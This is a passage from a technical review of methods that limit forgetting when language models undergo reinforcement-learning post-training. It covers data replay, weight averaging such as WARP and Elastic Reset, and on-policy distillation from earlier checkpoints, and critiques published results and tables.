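| With reweighted replay (RECAP) | 67.2 | 39.7 | 25.1 | 40.8 |

After reasoning training, the model scored 7.6 points lower on segmentation, the task of marking out an object in an image. Equal replay recovered all of this loss, but reasoning scores fell by 2.7 and 4.7 points. This is fairly good evidence of retention, because a general benefit from extra supervision would not raise segmentation scores while lowering reasoning scores. Replay did not protect text recognition, even though the added data included that skill. The KL penalty recovered text recognition but lowered the reasoning scores further.

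Some of the effect on segmentation may still come from new learning rather than reduced forgetting. The added object-location data train a closely related skill, and RECAP scored higher than the original model. A run on the added data alone would have shown how much the model learns from them.

RECAP, the paper's own method, adjusts the weight of each objective during training. Each objective gets a priority equal to the ratio of its previous average loss to its current one, plus a measure of how much the loss fluctuates. The weights are proportional to the exponential of the priority divided by 5. Late in training, an objective that has stopped improving has a priority near 1.0 and the fluctuating reasoning reward has one near 1.3, so their weights differ by only about 6%. RECAP scores 4.7 points higher on MathVerse than equal replay, which is surprising for such a small adjustment. Larger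 differences in weight early in training or variation between runs may account for part of the gain.

### Which examples to replay

A developer who fine-tunes someone else's open model often has no access to the original SFT data, but can instead use text that the model generated before the new training. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes further fine-tuning of Nemotron 3 Super, whose post-training data are public. The developers replayed some of those data and added responses from the unmodified model, aimed at abilities such as chat and instruction following. The same approach could work during RL. But self-generated examples would protect only the abilities that the prompts cover, and they would also preserve the old model's errors.

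When the original data are available but too large to replay in full, developers have to choose a sample, and one that protects one ability may do little for another. In Phan and colleagues' experiments, a replay set half the size of the reasoning data kept segmentation at 64.8%, but text recognition fell to 35.5%, lower than in any other run on the same model.

More replay also makes each update slower. InstructGPT used eight pretraining examples for every RL episode, which doubled the training time. With four examples per episode, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training. With 32, preliminary human ratings improved, but training took several times as long. Replay probably adds proportionally less training time for today's reasoning models, because much of the computing time in RL goes to generating long answers, and replayed examples need no generation.

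Old examples are harder to handle when they are worse than the new policy's answers. LUFFY ignores a demonstration when the model solves the problem every time, and MIFO collects only problems that the model seldom solves. These rules avoid pulling a good policy back towards a weaker teacher, but they also leave out the examples a developer would replay to keep an existing skill, at least until the model starts to fail on them. Developers could instead discard old examples that earn less reward than the policy's own responses, where a program can check the answers. Such a check may not exist for style, caution or honesty.

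Another approach is to detect forgetting during RL and correct it. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tracks which problems a model gains or loses the ability to solve during RLVR. Its method, ReMind, uses these changes to guide corrective training, without generating more answers per step. Its average score on eight benchmarks with images and text was 3.8 points higher than GRPO's and 3.4 points higher than DAPO's, and it also beat other forms of replay. The forgotten problems came from the RL training distribution, so the result may not extend to skills that RL never tests.

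Replay is also unnecessary when RL does not harm existing abilities. In *VerIF* (2025), RL on instruction following left general abilities intact and improved some scores in mathematics and conversation. A developer could first test a short run without replay to see which abilities, if any, need the extra data.

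## Averaging weights and distilling from earlier checkpoints

A KL penalty and replay both change the objective during RL, but developers can also restore some of an earlier model's behavior after RL or between RL stages. Weight averaging mixes the parameters of the earlier and later models. On-policy distillation trains the later model on its own samples to match the earlier model's token probabilities. Both methods need a saved checkpoint but not the original SFT examples.

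### Interpolating between two models

Let θ_SFT be the parameters before RL and θ_RL those after it. Weight averaging uses

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{SFT}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{RL}}$$

where α runs from 0, the SFT model, to 1, the RL model. This takes no training, so a developer can test many values of α and keep the best.

Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks normally produces a network that performs badly, because the two can store the same feature in different units and the average then combines unrelated weights. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network tend to keep their features in the same places. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) relies on linear mode connectivity, the observation that performance often stays high along the straight line between the weights of two such models. This is an empirical pattern with exceptions, and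 Harmon and colleagues found merging unreliable.

For models that are close together, there is a simple approximation for the KL divergence between them. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives it as

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta$$

where δ is the difference in parameters and *F* is the matrix form of the Fisher information used in EWC. Halving δ therefore cuts the KL to a quarter. If the reward rises in proportion to α, the model halfway along the line keeps half of the reward gain at a quarter of the KL. But an RL run that moved in a straight line and stopped halfway would do equally well, so the approximation does not explain why averaging might beat early stopping.

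### Averaging after RLHF

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared weight averaging with many other remedies on OpenLLaMA-3B. They first fine-tuned the model on shared ChatGPT conversations, then trained it to be helpful and harmless. Their main runs used rejection sampling instead of PPO. In each round, the model answered every prompt several times, and they fine-tuned it on the answers a reward model scored highest for each prompt before starting the next round.

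As the reward rose, scores fell steadily on French-to-English translation and on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP. Scores on common-sense questions (ARC, RACE and PIQA) rose at first and then fell. Lin and colleagues tried early stopping, penalties on parameter changes, LoRA and a distillation penalty on differences between the old and new models' outputs. All of these reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward. Averaging weights gave a better trade-off than nearly all of them across a range of settings. It also compared well with a KL penalty in PPO runs.

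Replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmark groups, even with four times as many replayed examples as RLHF examples. The replayed text was about 0.01% of the pretraining data, which may be why replay helped less here than in InstructGPT.

The trade-off depended on which layers were averaged. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first 8 of the 26 layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved. They suggest that early layers hold features such as word meanings, which are useful for both old and new tasks. If the two models have learned different useful features, the averaged model can use both sets.

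This led to a layer-wise variant, heterogeneous model averaging. It divides the network into three parts, each with its own α, and searches for the values that maximise the reward while keeping their mean fixed. This improved the trade-off further. Using six or nine parts worked slightly less well than using three, probably because the search overfitted the reward.

The table shows the layer-wise method on two 7-billion-parameter models, one built on Mistral-7B and the other on Gemma-7B. The win rate comes from GPT-4's judgements on a chat benchmark.

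| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| With layer-wise averaging | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| With layer-wise averaging | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, but most of the gains are small. Without the SFT models' scores, it is unclear how much of the original performance loss the averaging recovered. Zephyr-7B-β was trained with DPO, so its result does not involve online RL.

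Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they found reduced forgetting without hurting the reward. Their formula then gives the RLHF model only a fifth of the weight. So small a share seems unlikely to keep the whole reward gain, so it is worth testing several values before relying on this one.

### Averaging during RL

Elastic Reset applies averaging repeatedly within a single run. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, add three operations to ordinary RL:

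1. After every update, move a running average of the parameters a little towards the current policy: θ̄ ← ηθ̄ + (1 − η)θ.
2. At fixed intervals, replace the policy with this average.
3. Then set the average back to the initial model and continue.

The method does not reset the value function, which helps the policy recover quickly. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested it on the translation game, in which a sender translates French to English but receives a reward only for the final German translation. The table gives BLEU scores averaged over five runs.

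| Training | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver only | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Both, task reward only | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| With a KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| With replay of supervised data | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| With seeded iterated learning | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| With Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept the English as good as the untrained sender's and lost only 0.3 points of German. The final scores make it look somewhat better than it is, because the English had little time to drift again after the last reset. The runs lasted 50,000 updates with a reset every 23,000, so the last reset came only 4,000 updates before the end. However, throughout training, Elastic Reset also had the best English score at every level of German it reached.

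It is unclear why the resets work. With η = 0.99, a checkpoint from 500 updates ago has less than 1% of its original weight in the average. If the program updated the average after every step, as the paper describes, the average contained almost nothing of the initial model by the time of a reset. The jump in English would then come from averaging recent checkpoints, which may cancel out noise in their parameters, rather than from a return to the initial model.

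The experiment also casts doubt on seeded iterated learning, which had done well in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Noukhovitch and colleagues could not get it to beat plain RL, even after tuning it extensively and corresponding with its inventors.

On a second task, a small GPT-2 model learned to complete film reviews with positive sentiment. Elastic Reset scored 0.611 for sentiment, compared with 0.596 for PPO, and fitted real reviews slightly better. Both differences were within the margins of error. For a chatbot based on LLaMA-7B, the researchers also report better results than their baseline.

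WARP combines several forms of averaging:

1. Start several RL runs from the same model. Each has a KL penalty that measures distance from a moving average of its own policy instead of from the SFT model.
2. Merge the parameter changes from all the runs.
3. Interpolate from the merged model back towards the starting model, and use the result to start the next round.

The moving average takes 1% of its value from the current policy at each update, so the starting model's share falls to 37% after 100 updates and below 1% after 500. The penalty therefore soon stops tying the policy to the SFT model, which lets the reward rise further. The third step then pulls the model back.

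The merging step uses spherical interpolation, which preserves the size of the changes, whereas ordinary averaging can shrink them. If two runs move equally far from the start in perpendicular directions, their ordinary average is only 71% as far from the start as either run.

In experiments with Gemma 7B, WARP achieved a higher reward than ordinary RL at the same KL from the SFT model. KL is only a rough guide to forgetting, so this is weaker evidence of retention than benchmark scores would be. WARP also needs a lot of compute, since two rounds of five runs each would take ten RL runs. A moving average of the weights may be useful on its own. *EMAgnet* (2026) cites earlier work in which regularising towards such an average improved performance and stability in RLHF and other kinds of RL.

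### One step of on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation changes the model by training it, so it can restore one ability without moving all the parameters back along a line. The current model is the student, and an earlier checkpoint is the teacher. One step works as follows:

1. The student answers a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability that it would have given to each token.
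3. Each token receives an advantage, the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus that of the student's.
4. An RL update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

$$A_t=\ln\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\ln\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.61. If the student gives it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +1.10.

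On-policy distillation from an earlier checkpoint uses a KL penalty with no task reward. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, notes that RL code with a KL penalty needs only a one-line change to replace the reference model with the teacher. During RL, the penalty competes with the reward and applies only to the RL prompts, whereas distillation has no competing reward and lets the developer choose prompts that exercise the lost ability.

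The student still has to sample a behaviour before the update can reinforce it. Suppose the teacher starts a reply with a clarifying question 90% of the time, but the student now does so only 0.1% of the time. In the simplified model with a fixed list of answers, one distillation step moves the score for asking by about 0.009. An RL step with a reward of 1 for asking would move it by 0.001, so distillation is about nine times as fast, but both are slow.

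Using more of the teacher's probabilities helps with single tokens. The recipe for *Micius-Flash* (2026), an engineering model with four teachers, minimises the forward KL over the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and treats all other tokens as one category. In the example, this loss would move the score by 0.899 if a single token decides whether the model asks. The loss can restore a token the student never samples, but only at positions that the student's own answers reach.

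### Recovering instruction following

Thinking Machines used distillation to repair an assistant built on Qwen3-8B. The company first trained the model on its internal documents, then measured how well it answered questions about them and how well it followed instructions on the IF-eval benchmark. To repair the model, the company used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on general chat prompts unrelated to the documents.

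| Model | Questions about documents | IF-eval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| After training on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The 70% model after distillation | 41 | 83 |

Distillation recovered four of the six points lost on IF-eval, and the score on the documents also rose. This shows that an earlier checkpoint can restore behaviour without erasing newer knowledge. However, the loss came from supervised training on documents, not RL, so the experiment does not show that the method can reverse losses caused by RL. The loss was also small compared with the 40 points lost by the model trained on documents alone.

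Saved answers from the earlier model may not be a safe substitute. When Thinking Machines used SFT to train Qwen3-32B on the model's own samples, the model's IF-eval score fell at every practical learning rate. The company suggests that each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so each update shifts the model a little and the samples gradually become off-policy. Chen and colleagues also found heavy forgetting under self-SFT.

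### Repairs between RL stages

Several open models released in 2026 use distillation to recover abilities lost during RL itself. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model trained with SFT and then a series of RL stages, each for a different kind of task. The losses differed by stage. RL with verifiable rewards often shortened the model's reasoning, which could hurt its performance in mathematics. RL on instruction following could make its chat answers less appealing, and RLHF could weaken its instruction following.

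A distillation stage with three teachers followed about 250 steps of RL. The mathematics teacher was the original SFT checkpoint, which is direct evidence that the model had lost some of what SFT taught it during RL. The loss seems to have been small. In a test that used only mathematics prompts, distillation raised the 2025 AIME score from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, matching the teacher. GRPO from the same starting point reached 91.0% after 25 steps. A difference of about 2 points is less than one AIME question, so it is weak evidence about mathematics in general.

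The effect on chat was much larger. The teacher for chat was a separate copy of the SFT model that had gone through RLHF.

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation needed about a third as many steps as the longer RLHF run, not counting the teacher's training. Some of the gain must be new ability rather than recovered ability, because the teacher had learned from RLHF after SFT.

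The model kept its ability to follow instructions through the whole sequence, scoring 83.1% on the IFBench benchmark after the first RL stage and 82.9% at the end. The distillation stage included a teacher for this ability and the later RLHF stage had a KL penalty, so it is unclear how much the model needed these protections. With an earlier model, Yang and colleagues also found that RL in one area rarely harmed performance in areas trained before it.

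*GLM-5* (2026) explains that optimising for one goal after another can gradually degrade earlier abilities. The final training stage is meant to recover them by using checkpoints from the earlier SFT and RL stages as teachers, with each teacher's prompts drawn from its own RL training set. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) points out that Thinking Machines addressed the same problem on a smaller scale. Using this stage shows that GLM-5's developers expected losses between stages, but not how large those losses were.

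### Training specialists separately

To build MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, Xiaomi trained a separate specialist for each area and distilled them all into one student, instead of training one model on one area after another. Each prompt goes to the teacher for its area, and where no specialist is better, the teacher is the student's own starting checkpoint. The table shows some of the scores before and after distillation from the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026).

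| Benchmark | Before | Best teacher | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 84.9 | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

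The student matched or nearly matched its teachers in mathematics and programming, but the report's claim that the method preserves the best teacher's performance in every area is too strong. The student's creative writing score fell by 3.9 points even though the teacher was an earlier checkpoint of the student, so distillation can cause some forgetting too. On web search, the student gained only 2.9 of a possible 9.2 points. This was the one benchmark whose best teacher came from SFT rather than RL, and that teacher may have behaved in ways that the student rarely sampled.

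In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with others under more controlled conditions. They trained three specialists from one SFT checkpoint of Qwen3-30B-A3B, then tried several ways to produce a single model with all three abilities. The table shows the percentage of each specialist's gain over the SFT model that the combined model achieved.

| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software repair | Average |
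|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL on all areas together | 89 | 91 | 84 | 88 |
| RL on one area after another | 57 | 98 | 78 | 78 |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 81 | 101 | 65 | 82 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 40 | 33 | 25 | 33 |
| Adding the specialists' weight changes | 73 | 100 | 84 | 86 |
| On-policy distillation | 91 | 95 | 95 | 94 |

The second row shows that forgetting can be uneven between RL stages. Instruction following was trained first and kept 98% of its gain through two later stages. Mathematics was trained second, and its score fell while the model trained on software. Forgetting may not explain the whole shortfall in mathematics, though, because software repair also reached only 78%, even though it was trained last.

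Plain averaging did badly because the average of three specialists contains only a third of each one's changes, and it achieved about a third of their gains. Adding the changes together, a method called task arithmetic, worked almost as well as joint RL. Ma and colleagues warn that merging depends heavily on the coefficients. Distillation had the best average score and the most even results, but its lead in mathematics is based on two 30-problem contests, and joint RL beat it on one of them.

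Other developers have adopted distillation with several teachers. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V4 uses it in place of a mixed RL stage. According to the RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Nemotron 3 Ultra uses more than ten teachers over two rounds. The RLHF Book's survey also describes MAI-Thinking-1, which instead combines three specialists through ordinary SFT on their outputs, followed by more RL.

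### Cost, data and lost reward

Averaging two finished models needs no training data and almost no computation beyond testing the result. Elastic Reset adds only a copy of the parameters, which can be kept in ordinary memory. Distillation requires prompts, samples from the student and a pass through the teacher for every sample. Ma and colleagues ran the teachers while the student was still generating other answers, which added almost no time.

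Distilling a behaviour takes much less compute than learning it by RL. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics by RL, then distilled the result back into the original model. Distillation matched the RL model in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for RL, and the company estimates that it used 50 to 100 times less compute. When distillation is used to restore forgotten behaviour, the earlier checkpoint is the teacher, so no compute is needed to train one. If a developer has to train new specialists as teachers first, the total should include the compute for their RL.

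Two recent papers question parts of the standard method. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) argues that distilling on stored samples from the student is often better than generating new ones throughout training. The blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026) summarises *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which found that scoring only the sampled token is surprisingly brittle on long tasks, where agents need the method most.

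Averaging usually reduces both the gains from RL and the forgetting, because a single value of α controls both. Distillation can preserve most of the gains if the earlier checkpoint is the teacher only on prompts for the lost ability, or if a second teacher covers what the model learned in RL. If the SFT model were the only teacher on the RL prompts, distillation would undo RL.

Distillation depends on someone noticing which abilities were lost. Yang and colleagues chose the strongest checkpoint for each group of benchmarks as a teacher, so an ability that no benchmark covers, such as admitting that a question has no answer, would have no teacher and no prompts for distillation. Averaging weights moves every behaviour back towards the earlier model, including untested ones.
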